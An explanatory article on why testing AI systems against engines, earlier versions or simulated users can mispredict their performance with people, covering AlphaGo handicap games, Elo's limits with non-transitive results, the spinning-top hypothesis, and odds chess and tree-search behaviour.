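# Why tests against AI stand-ins mispredict how systems behave with real people

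## What does it mean to test an AI against a stand-in for people?

Many AI systems end up dealing with people, who may be opponents in a game, partners in a task or users who want help. Developers often test these systems against other programs that take the person's place, called stand-ins or proxies. A chess engine plays thousands of games against rival engines, and a customer-service assistant answers questions from a second language model that poses as the customer. Testing with stand-ins is cheap and fast, and it sometimes predicts quite well what will happen with people, but sometimes the prediction is badly wrong.

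An early and very public example comes from the board game Go. In May 2017, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. A weaker player may start with a few extra stones, and the number that makes the contest even is a traditional measure of the gap in strength. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told a forum at the event that DeepMind had measured successive versions of the program this way. *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017) reports that the version that beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015 could give four stones to the best earlier programs. The version that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 could give three stones to the Fan Hui version, and the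 newest version, AlphaGo Master, was another three stones stronger.

Silver cautioned that Master's three-stone advantage over the 2016 version of AlphaGo does not necessarily convert into a handicap against humans. Master may therefore be unable to give Lee Sedol three stones, even though the 2016 version beat him 4–1 on even terms. Professional players told Okun that one possible reason is that AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead. Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player* includes an explanation that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave after the first game against Ke Jie: the program maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In that game AlphaGo took an early lead of 10 to 15 points and won by half a point.

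When the weaker version gets three extra stones against the stronger one, it is far ahead before the first move. It may therefore give points away from the start, giving the stronger version repeated chances to catch up. A person with the same three stones might guard every point. If so, the three-stone figure partly measures how badly the older program protects a lead. Players on a Go forum discussed another possibility in *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?* They suggested that a new version might reliably exploit the particular weakness Lee Sedol had found in the fourth game of the match, in which case a big handicap between versions would show little more than the repair of one flaw. Both explanations are guesses, and DeepMind did not settle the matter in Wuzhen, where Ke Jie played without a handicap and lost all three games.

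Some evidence from a human player came nine years later. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap in a three-game match against KataGo, an open-source program that Go players generally consider much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by eleven and a half points. Two stones are worth about 17 points, and *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) describes how Shin set out to protect that lead in the second game, with an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. AlphaGo may have lacked this kind of care when it received a handicap from its successor.

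The result fits Silver's warning but can't confirm it. KataGo is a different program from AlphaGo Master, and three games are very few. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the organisers chose these terms to make the chances roughly equal. Unlike Lee Sedol in 2016, Shin had also been able to learn from such programs, and the article says AI has had a major influence on his approach to the game.

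### Four kinds of stand-in

DeepMind's handicap measurement tested a system against its own earlier versions. Developers also test against programs built separately for the same task. The 2015 AlphaGo, for instance, won 494 of its 495 games against rival Go programs. Neither kind of opponent is meant to resemble people, so these tests can predict results with people only to the extent that good play against a program is also good play against a person.

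Developers train human-like networks on records of human games to predict the move a person would make in a given position, mistakes included. AlphaGo began with such a network, which DeepMind trained on 30 million positions from the games of strong amateurs. On positions it had not seen before, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time.

The usual stand-in for testing AI assistants is a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the user. The tester gives it a goal, such as changing a flight, and perhaps a personality and some facts to reveal only when asked. The simulator then exchanges messages with the assistant, and the tester scores the outcome.

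All four appeal mainly for practical reasons. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a test with people requires approval from an ethics board, then recruiting participants, coordinating them and measuring how they do. This is far slower and more expensive than running a fixed benchmark. In Go, for example, DeepMind trained part of the 2015 AlphaGo on 30 million games that the program played against itself. Shin's second game against KataGo lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes, and at that pace 30 million games played one at a time would take more than 16,000 years.

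Programs also make a test repeatable. A tester can restore the same opponent, with the same settings and random numbers, and change only the system under test. People get tired, learn from one game to the next, and can't come to the same problem fresh a second time. Repeatability is useful scientifically, but it comes from removing some of the variation that a deployed system will have to handle. Kulveit and colleagues think that simulated users based on current language models probably underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotional states and the diversity of real users. They would use simulators for quick screening and early design work, and keep tests with real participants for systems close to release.

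### Self-play and tree search

Many game programs use copies of themselves for training as well as testing. In self-play, a program plays against itself or its earlier versions and then trains on the results. Understanding what it learns requires knowing the parts of a program like AlphaGo.

AlphaGo has a policy network, which takes a position and gives each possible move a probability, high for moves that look promising. It also has a value network, which takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from there. A tree search puts the two together by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. It proceeds in small steps, or visits:

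1. Starting from the current position, the search follows a line of moves, at each turn favouring moves that the policy network rates highly or that have done well on earlier visits, with some allowance for moves it has rarely tried.
2. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the value network estimates who is winning there.
3. The search carries this estimate back along the line and updates the average for every move on the way.

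After a set number of visits, the program plays the move that looks best, usually the one with the most visits. More visits mean a deeper and wider search. The policy network greatly reduces the work, because the search rarely examines moves that the network gives a very low probability. According to Okun, AlphaGo in 2016 examined 100,000 moves per second and searched up to 50 moves ahead, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 100 million per second.

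The search uses the same two networks to simulate the opponent's turns. AlphaGo therefore plans as though its human opponent would choose moves much as AlphaGo does.

In self-play training, the search, with its thousands of visits, generally finds better moves than the policy network would pick on its own. Developers therefore train the policy network to pick the moves that the whole system chose after searching, and they adjust the value network in a similar way. The improved networks make the next search stronger, and the process repeats. *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, a Go forum post by pookpooi, relays notes on Silver's talk which say that DeepMind repeated this loop "many times" to produce Master. Earlier versions had learned from hundreds of thousands of human games. DeepMind trained Master's networks entirely on games by its predecessors because, Silver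 said, those games were by then the best data available. They were the best examples of strong Go but a much poorer sample of what human opponents might do, since a position that AlphaGo's predecessors never reached would be missing from the data however often people reached it.

### What a rating measures

Developers usually report the results of such games as Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

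E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Suppose A is rated 200 points above B. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so E = 1/1.32, or about 0.76. A should score roughly 76 points in 100 games.

pookpooi read DeepMind's 2017 chart by eye as putting the 2016 AlphaGo near 3,700 and Master near 4,800. With a gap of 1,100 points the formula gives Master an expected score of 0.998, so the older version would win about two games in a thousand. That is a statement about two programs playing each other. It does not say how either would do against Ke Jie.

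The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player leaves its predictions unchanged. If no program has ever played a person, the programs' ratings and the people's ratings therefore have no common scale. A few games between the groups are enough to line up the scales, but the predictions for every other pairing between the groups then rest on those few games and on the assumption that one number per player is enough. That assumption can fail, most clearly when results are non-transitive, with A beating B and B beating C, yet C beating A. A rating therefore summarizes results within the pool that produced it, and using it outside that pool is an extrapolation that may turn out right.

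### Level, ranking and failure errors

"The stand-in was wrong" can mean several different things, and a test may be sound in one respect and misleading in another.

A level error occurs when the score with stand-ins is higher or lower than the score with people. For example, an assistant might complete 80% of its tasks with simulated users but 60% with real ones, so anyone who relied on the simulation would promise customers too much.

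In a ranking error, tests with stand-ins rank systems in a different order than tests with people would. Say a second assistant scores 75% with simulated users and 65% with real ones. The developer would release the first assistant, and customers would get the worse product. A similar error has turned up in tests of an AI working alone, without a stand-in. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people struggled to predict a more complex model and to judge when to rely on it.

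A failure error occurs when the failures that appear with stand-ins differ from those that occur with people, regardless of the score. Researchers at MIT, UC Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. DeepLearning.AI's *Champion Model Is No Go* explains that it won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, in positions where KataGo was losing, using moves that even a middling human could counter. The flaw was real, but those games alone would give a misleading picture of how KataGo loses to people, if it loses to them at all.

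A test can make one of these errors without the others. If every assistant scores 20 points lower with people than with simulators, the simulated scores are all too high, but the ranking is correct. If two assistants score 70% and 60% with simulators and 60% and 70% with people, the average is correct, but a developer relying on the simulated scores would choose the worse assistant. An assistant might also fail one conversation in five with both kinds of user for different reasons. With simulators it might lose track of a long list of conditions, while with people it might misread a terse message full of typing errors. Both scores would be 80%, but a developer who fixed the failures found in simulation might see no gain after release.

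How much each error matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Choosing between two versions requires only ranking them correctly, so a simulator that overrates both equally is good enough. Deciding whether to release a system requires an accurate estimate of how well it performs with people, and fixing it requires knowing which failures occur with them. DeepMind's handicap games, for example, are good evidence that Master was stronger than its predecessor, but much weaker evidence of how many handicap stones a professional would need against it.

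### The average person and the most determined one

The right stand-in depends on which people the test is supposed to predict. To estimate how often customers will get their refunds, a company needs a stand-in that makes typical users' requests and mistakes. A company worried about fraud needs one that acts like the rare person who will spend a week looking for a way to get refunds they aren't owed.

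Even a perfect imitation of typical users would serve that second purpose poorly. Suppose one user in 10,000 would find a particular exploit. A test with 500 faithful simulated users has about a 95% chance of missing it (0.9999^500 ≈ 0.95). Among a million real users, about a hundred would find it, and any of them could publish the method for the rest.

A Go program's results against someone exploiting its weakness can differ greatly from its results against typical opponents. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* reports that in February 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by exploiting a weakness in the program. Shin Jin-seo, a far stronger player, needed two extra stones to win two games out of three against a later KataGo. Pelrine's record didn't predict how an ordinary amateur, or even a champion playing normal Go, would do against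 the program. But for someone who has to rely on such a system while others try to beat it, those 15 games may be more informative than thousands of games against typical opponents.

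## Why can one strength rating fail against a new kind of opponent?

A single Elo rating per player works best when results are transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Here, "beats" means scoring more than half the points on average. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game whose results are not transitive. The table shows the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

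| | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, so no choice is better than the others on average. Elo therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest between any two, even though rock always beats scissors. Playing more games would not correct this, because the rating depends on a player's total score, which is the same for all three.

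In chess and Go, an expert beats a beginner whatever their styles. But a game decided mostly by strength can also have a smaller element of rock-paper-scissors, where the result depends on which styles meet. Ratings fitted to games between programs may hide this element until a person plays.

### Separating strength from style

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, showed how to split a table of results into these two parts. The first step is to convert each score into an advantage, which is the Elo rating gap that would predict that score. A score of 76% is an advantage of 200 points, 50% is zero, and 36% is a disadvantage of 100. A player's rating is its average advantage over everyone in the pool. The cyclic part is what remains of each pair's advantage after subtracting the gap between their ratings.

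The remainders average out to zero for every player, so a player who does better than its rating against some opponents must do worse than its rating against others. Rock-paper-scissors is all remainder, while a pool that Elo describes perfectly has none. You can test whether Elo fits any three players by adding A's advantage over B, B's over C and C's over A. If Elo is exactly right, the sum is zero because the ratings cancel. Otherwise, no choice of ratings can reproduce all three scores.

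Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that such a split exists for a very broad class of two-player games. However, the split depends on which population of players is used for the averages. In a pool of engines, the rating part is average strength against engines, which need not equal average strength against people.

Predicting individual pairs requires some description of the cyclic part too. The 2018 method gives each player two extra numbers, a and b, and adds a term to the rating gap:

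advantage of i over j = r_i − r_j + (a_i b_j − b_i a_j)

One can think of (a, b) as a player's position on a map of styles. The new term changes sign when i and j trade places, so whatever one player gains from the difference in styles, the other loses. If one pair of numbers per player isn't enough to describe the results, adding more pairs can capture more of the cyclic part.

The 2018 paper tried this on seven variants of AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle, including one AlphaGo variant that used the value network and another that used the policy network.

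| Pairing (score of the first-named) | Actual | Elo's prediction | With two style numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network variant v. policy-network variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network variant v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. value-network variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo named the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Better fitting could not have solved the problem, because no set of single ratings could name all three favourites correctly. The richer formula's closer fit is not very surprising in itself, since it has more freedom to fit the data.

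### A ranking that reverses

In an invented example, a developer has two chess systems, X and Y, and wants to release the one that will do better against people. The developer tests both against an engine, E, as a stand-in for the people who will play the system, all of whom play like one human, H.

| Player | r | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (engine stand-in) | 2800 | 1 | 0 |
| H (human) | 2800 | 0 | 1 |
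| X | 2900 | −2 | −1 |
| Y | 2900 | 1 | 1 |

Let one unit of the style term be worth 100 Elo points, so that the advantage of i over j is r_i − r_j + 100(a_i b_j − b_i a_j). Then:

- X against E: 100 + 100[(−2)(0) − (−1)(1)] = 200, a score of 76%.
- X against H: 100 + 100[(−2)(1) − (−1)(0)] = −100, a score of 36%.
- Y against E: 100 + 100[(1)(0) − (1)(1)] = 0, a score of 50%.
- Y against H: 100 + 100[(1)(1) − (1)(0)] = 200, a score of 76%.

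The developer sees X score 76% and Y score 50%, releases X, and X loses to people whom Y would have beaten comfortably. The test has made a ranking error, as well as a large level error for both systems. The developer could not have predicted this from the r values, because E and H have the same r, as do X and Y, so r alone predicts 64% in all four pairings. The reversal comes from a cycle in which X beats E, E beats H by 64% to 36%, and H beats X by the same margin. The three advantages add up to 200 + 100 + 100 = 400, but under Elo they would have to add up to zero.

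With these particular numbers, a match between X and Y would have hinted at trouble, because Y wins it with 64%. But a result between two systems doesn't generally show which of them does better against a third. Rock beats scissors, for example, but loses to paper, which scissors beats.

In the example, the style terms favour Y over X by 300 points against H, so X would have needed an r more than 300 points above Y's to stay ahead. A new version that gains several hundred points against other engines will probably also do better against people, unless its style has become much less suited to playing them. But a slight difference in style between the test engines and people is enough to cancel a gain of only 20 points.

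### Transitive results that Elo still gets wrong

Elo can also mislead when there is no cycle. Its formula requires advantages to add up, so that A's advantage over C equals A's over B plus B's over C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give a family of three-player games that are transitive but don't meet this requirement.

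In one member of that family, A scores 55% against B and 55% against C, while B scores 95% against C. A is the best player, since it beats both of the others. If every pair plays equally often, A gets 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 points per round and B gets 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Elo fits the ratings so that each player's predicted total equals its actual total, so B is rated about 77 points higher than A. Elo therefore predicts that A will score 39% against B, instead of the true 55%. Because each player has only one rating, B's high score against C also raises its predicted score against A.

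Something similar could easily happen with a weak stand-in. A system that beats the stand-in almost every time would gain rating relative to one that beats it less often, even if the second system is better against strong people.

Bertrand and Elo's other critics can still rank players. Bertrand and colleagues describe each player by two numbers, u and v, and make the advantage of i over j proportional to u_i v_j − v_i u_j. This is the earlier style term without a separate rating. They call a game with this formula a disc game and plot its players as points in a plane. The game is fully cyclic if the points surround the origin and fully transitive if the origin lies outside the region they span. Any table of results is a sum of disc games, and the paper proves that at most one game in the sum is transitive.

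In the transitive case one can choose the numbers so that every v is positive, and the formula becomes

v_i v_j (u_i/v_i − u_j/v_j).

A player's strength is the ratio u/v, and the player with the higher ratio is the favourite. The number v measures consistency. A player with a high v reliably beats weaker players and reliably loses to stronger ones. When every v equals 1, the formula is Elo's. In the three-player example, the formula rates A as the strongest but very inconsistent, and B as somewhat weaker but far more consistent, which puts them in the right order.

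Bertrand and colleagues also applied the method to people. They took 4.7 million games from the chess site Lichess in which players rated at least 2400 met players rated at least 2200. The main disc game was fully transitive when they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. It was less clearly transitive when they included pairs with fewer games, which is a reason for caution about small samples. The chess result supports the use of ratings among strong human players, at least those who play each other very often. Professional StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, looked less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

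### The mix of opponents

Elo ratings depend on total scores, so they also depend on who is in the pool. Suppose X and Y from the invented example each play ten opponents, nine that play like E and one that plays like H. X scores 72% overall and Y scores 53%. With five opponents of each sort, X scores 56% and Y scores 63%. Both sets of results are accurate, and neither depends on luck. X gets the higher rating whenever more than about 61% of the opponents play like E, so a pool made up almost entirely of engines will favour X even if it includes a few people.

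Near-copies of an opponent make this worse because they look like additional evidence. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. The many close games against copies of B pull the ratings of A and C together and outweigh the games between A and C, where the difference is large. Pools of engines are likely to contain many near-copies, especially when a developer tests a new version against many of its predecessors.

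A single strength rating can also fail outside games. Some evaluations of language models treat each prompt as an opponent. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), the Elo ratings became steadily more skewed as the evaluators added near-duplicates of adversarial prompts.

Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called Nash averaging. In a two-player game where one side's win is the other's loss, there is always a player, or a random mix of players, that no other choice from the pool beats on average. Nash averaging rates every player by its results against that choice. In rock-paper-scissors, it is a mix of one third each. If someone adds a second copy of scissors, the two copies share the third between them and all ratings stay equal, whereas simple averaging would rate rock above paper. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended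 the idea to games with any number of players, including games in which the players' interests partly coincide.

Nash averaging solves the problem of copies, but it can't make up for a lack of people in the data. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as its data, and no reweighting of engines can show how a system would fare against an opponent unlike any of them. The resulting mix of opponents is also hard to beat rather than typical. When Lanctot and colleagues used Nash averaging to compare eight programs on 54 Atari video games, all the weight fell on four games. After they added human scores and a program that acts at random, the weight again fell on four games, only one of them from the first set. Predicting results with ordinary customers requires weights that reflect how often each kind of customer turns up.

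### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the amount of non-transitivity in a game, where strategies beat one another in cycles as in rock-paper-scissors, depends on the level of play. They hypothesize that if all possible strategies were stacked by strength, with the width at each height showing how many beat one another in cycles, the stack would look like a spinning top. It would be narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where there are many styles with different weaknesses. It would narrow again toward the top, because strong players have fewer weaknesses and the outcome depends more on skill than on style. If so, non-transitivity should matter less and less as players approach the top.

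The paper gives a theorem about the wide middle. It calls a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. In any such game, for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^n players (rounded down to a whole number), there are strategies that produce exactly that table.

The proof constructs the strategies directly. Each strategy has an identity number, which it encodes in its opening moves. Both strategies then look up in the table which of them should win and play the rest of the game to produce that result, with the loser cooperating. If the table is one giant cycle, the strategies beat one another in that same cycle.

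The researchers calculated that tic-tac-toe players can each signal 5.58 bits of information through their moves, enough to produce any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. In Go, each player can signal at least 1,000 bits by filling one half of the board in an order that encodes the message. Either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the next.

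We can learn little about real opponents from these enormous numbers. No person or serious engine would play a strategy that uses its first 180 moves to announce its identity and then throws the game on cue, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem proves that the rules of Go allow cycles, but not that competent players form them.

The evidence for the shape comes from nine games: Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, tic-tac-toe, a reversed tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. The researchers generated about 1,000 programs for each of the eight board games, including some designed to lose, by varying how deeply a standard search looked ahead and how it made random choices.

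To measure width, the researchers found the mix of programs that no other program beats on average and grouped its members into a cluster. They then removed those programs and repeated the process with the rest. A program that beats all the others forms a cluster by itself, and rock, paper and scissors form a cluster of three, so large clusters suggest cycles. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength. In Blotto, a game from game theory about dividing troops between battlefields, the clusters kept growing as strength increased, so this pattern isn't just an artefact of the clustering method.

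StarCraft II is the weakest of the nine cases. The data came from 900 agents that DeepMind created while training its program AlphaStar. DeepMind trained new agents to beat the existing ones, so the earliest agents lose to almost all the others, which by itself produces a narrow bottom. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training more than the game.

The narrow top matters most to anyone who relies on engine ratings, but small boards limit what we can conclude about it. On a 3×3 board, a deep search comes close to perfect play. Two perfect players can't beat each other over a pair of games with sides switched, so cycles have to disappear. On a full-sized board, even the best programs may be far from perfect. KataGo's losses to a much weaker program suggest that a program can be far better than every human without being near the narrow top.

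### Cycles among human chess players

Every strategy in that study was a program. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) pointed out in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that people may play quite differently from programs of the same strength. They cited earlier work in which the chess engine Stockfish imitated weaker players poorly when its search was cut short to match their strength. They therefore looked for the spinning top in human games, using more than a billion records from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server.

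Few pairs of people have played each other often enough to estimate a score between them, so the researchers grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one player. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month to keep the years comparable. For each pair of bands, they averaged the results with each band playing White. Where there were no such games, they used the score that Elo predicts.

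They then measured non-transitivity by the size of the clusters described above and by the number of three-way cycles, in which band A outscores band B, B outscores C, and C outscores A. Both measures peaked between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side, on both sites and in every year they examined. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, later found the same shape in a much smaller set of about 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

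This fits well with the transitive results that Bertrand and colleagues found for Lichess players above 2200. But the study groups players by rating, so it can only show whether people at one rating level do unexpectedly well or badly against people at another. An attacking player might beat a positional one who beats a defensive one, but if all three have the same rating, they fall in the same band and their differences average out. Cycles between individuals could therefore be much more common than the study suggests.

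Some of the measured cycles may also be due to chance. The largest clusters contained around 50 bands, so the bands must have been narrow, and neighbouring bands would be almost equal in strength. If two bands are 10 Elo points apart, the stronger should score 51.4%, but in 100 games without draws the weaker would still finish ahead about 35% of the time. The count of cycles uses only who came out ahead, not by how much, so these chance results can create cycles even among players whom Elo describes perfectly. Filling gaps in the data with Elo's own predictions has the opposite effect, because those predictions can't form cycles among themselves. If more gaps were filled at very high and very low ratings, that would help make both ends of the spinning top look narrow. One way to settle this would be to simulate results from a pure Elo model, with the same number of games in every cell, and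 see how much of a spinning top still appears.

Sanjaya and colleagues also noticed that most players are rated between 1300 and 1700, and that players often complain of being stuck there. They suggest that cycles may be the reason, since a player at that level has to learn to handle many different counter-strategies. That is plausible, but most rating systems have a crowded middle, so the fact that cycles and player numbers peak in the same range is weak evidence for it.

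### The missing games between engines and people

The results of every possible matchup could go in one large table, with every engine and every person listed along both sides. Czarnecki and colleagues filled in parts of the corner where programs play programs, and Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the corner where people play people, with players grouped into bands. A developer needs the results for engines against people, and neither study has an entry there. Even if both corners were perfectly transitive, the engines could still rank differently against people than against each other.

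Ratings from different groups of human players are fairly easy to convert. Many chess players have ratings on several sites and in official over-the-board systems, and Sanjaya and colleagues used these players to show that the relationship between one system's ratings and another's is roughly linear. Converting an engine's rating to a human scale would require a similar record of its games against people.

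The Xiangqi study comes closer than most to testing whether an advantage over another program holds against people. Li and colleagues trained a program, JiangJun, specifically to cope with cycles. It beat a program trained in the standard way more than 85% of the time, and it won 99.41% of its games against people on the messaging service WeChat, where the researchers collected over 7,000 games. But we would need the standard program's results against the same people to know whether JiangJun's advantage holds there too. Even then, if both programs won nearly every game, we would learn very little from comparing them.

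In the invented example, a few games against people would be enough to place them on the engines' map. H's results against E, X and Y give three equations, which have exactly one solution for H's three unknown numbers, r, a and b. But this works only because games between the engines had already shown where each engine stands on a and b. If all the engines in a pool handle some type of position equally badly, and none of them ever steers for it, the weakness won't show up in their games against one another. Balduzzi and colleagues made the general point in 2019 that a player who appears to be dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

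Style effects make little practical difference when a top engine plays a person on even terms. With a rating lead of 1,000 points, the engine should score 99.7%, and a style effect worth 200 points to the person would lower that only to 99%. But if a handicap of extra stones or missing pieces cancels the whole rating lead, the same 200 points would lower the engine's expected score from 50% to 24%.

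## Why can deeper search make a chess engine weaker against people?

A large enough handicap can bring a top chess engine down to the level of an amateur. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large it must be by playing odds games against Stockfish 14, in which the engine started with one or more pieces missing. titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 on the international scale and gives Stockfish's as 3549. The Elo formula predicts that, without a handicap, a player rated that far below the engine will score less than one point in a million games.

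| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | One loss in 10 games, a win rate of about 90% |
| Two bishops | Lost, won, lost, won |
| Rook | About 20 losses before the first draw, and about 30 more games before the first win |
| Knight | Lost every game |

The samples are small, but two extra bishops helped titotal far more than an extra rook, even though the usual count values two bishops at six pawns and a rook at five. titotal's explanation is that the extra rook sits in its corner for much of the game, so the player has to survive the opening against an engine with practically equal forces.

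With an extra queen, it was enough to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. The player starts with 39 points of material against the engine's 30. Once both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, so the player's advantage has grown from 30% to 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to cause trouble with.

titotal offered the experiment as an analogy for a conflict between people and a much more intelligent AI, in which a big enough advantage in resources might decide the outcome. But Stockfish is a poor guide to how well an engine can play without a queen. Its developers built and tuned it for games that start with equal forces, and its search expects the opponent to find the best reply every time. Other engines do much better. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025), reports generally losing blitz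 games to a bot that starts without its queen. Kaufman helps develop that bot and several others for odds games, all based on the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero.

titotal's games can't show how much of Stockfish's trouble came from expecting perfect replies and how much from unfamiliar positions. Experiments with Leela's search give a clearer answer, because they compare different ways of modelling the opponent.

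### Playing for a guarantee or for mistakes

Most chess engines use some form of minimax search, which scores each position by assuming that the engine will play its best move and the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis about a chess engine that learns by self-play, describes a case in which one move leads to a better position than another unless the opponent finds an extremely complicated reply. A weak player would probably miss that reply, but almost all engines reject the move anyway because counting on mistakes is risky.

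This caution has a mathematical justification. Perfect minimax play secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. If both sides play this way, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing only its own play.

The strategy with the best guaranteed result may still do much worse against a particular opponent than one that exploits that opponent's mistakes, but exploiting mistakes generally makes a player exploitable too. A Lichess blog post, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain this. Choosing among the three options at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average against anyone, even someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper would beat that person every round, until they noticed and switched to scissors.

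How much this matters in chess depends on the position. On even terms against a strong opponent, an engine may be able to guarantee a draw, which is worth protecting. An engine that is missing its queen can guarantee only a loss, so it risks little by gambling. In that position, a perfect minimax player would have no reason to prefer one move to another, since every move loses against perfect replies. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, makes a similar point in the forum thread *Search Question* (2024). An engine that correctly classified every position as won, drawn or lost, but used no other information, would never throw away a win or a draw, but it wouldn't put any pressure on the opponent either.

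Real engines also estimate how bad a lost position is. Without its queen, Stockfish therefore plays for the position that looks least bad after the best replies, even if a person could easily win it by trading pieces. The Lichess post shows a Leela odds bot retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this makes its position objectively worse. Against someone following titotal's plan, the retreat could be the better choice.

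### How PUCT comes to expect the best reply

Leela Chess Zero uses the same kind of search as AlphaGo, so a position's score is an average over all visits, including visits to poor replies. The rule that directs the visits is called PUCT. At each position on the way down the tree, it calculates a total for every possible move a,

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

and follows the move with the highest total. Q(a) is the average value found so far after the move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move. N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n(a) is the number to this move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The second term falls each time the search visits the move.

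On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so visits gradually concentrate on the replies that hurt the engine most. In an invented example, an engine far behind in material has two possible moves. One is a quiet move worth 0.10, on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The other sets a trap and is worth 0.02 if the opponent refutes it and 0.60 otherwise.

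From the opponent's side, the refutation is worth 0.98 and the mistake 0.40. Suppose that the mistake looks natural, so the network gives it a probability of 0.8 and the refutation 0.2. Let c be 1.5, let each reply return the same value on every visit, and count a reply as 0 until the search first tries it. (Programs differ on this last convention.) The visits that pass through the trap then go as follows:

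1. The first eight go to the mistake. At that point its total is 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.8 × √8/9, or about 0.78. The untried refutation has 1.5 × 0.2 × √8, or about 0.85, so it gets the ninth visit.
2. The search now discovers that the refutation is worth 0.98 to the opponent and keeps returning to it. After 20 visits, 12 have gone to the refutation, or 60%. The trap's average value to the engine is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.60, or about 0.25, so it looks much better than the quiet move.
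3. The mistake still gets an occasional visit, but its share keeps falling. After 250 visits it is about 12%, and the trap's average value is about 0.09, slightly worse than the quiet move.
4. After 10,000 visits the refutation has 98%, and the trap is worth only 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.60, or about 0.03.

The engine would now choose the quiet move. But the chance that a person will miss the refutation does not depend on how many visits the engine makes. If people miss it 40% of the time, the trap is still worth 0.25 against them, so the deep search loses the engine 0.15 points. The trap is the better choice if more than about 14% of opponents would fall into it.

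There is a simple formula for how quickly the mistake fades. Because PUCT always follows the highest total, it keeps the totals of the competing replies roughly level. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the distribution that the visits approach as the one that makes all the totals equal. When N is large, the share of visits that go to an inferior reply is therefore roughly

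c · P / (d · √N),

where d is how much worse the reply is than the best one. Here it gives 1.5 × 0.8 / (0.58 × 100), or about 2%, after 10,000 visits. Quadrupling the search halves the mistake's share.

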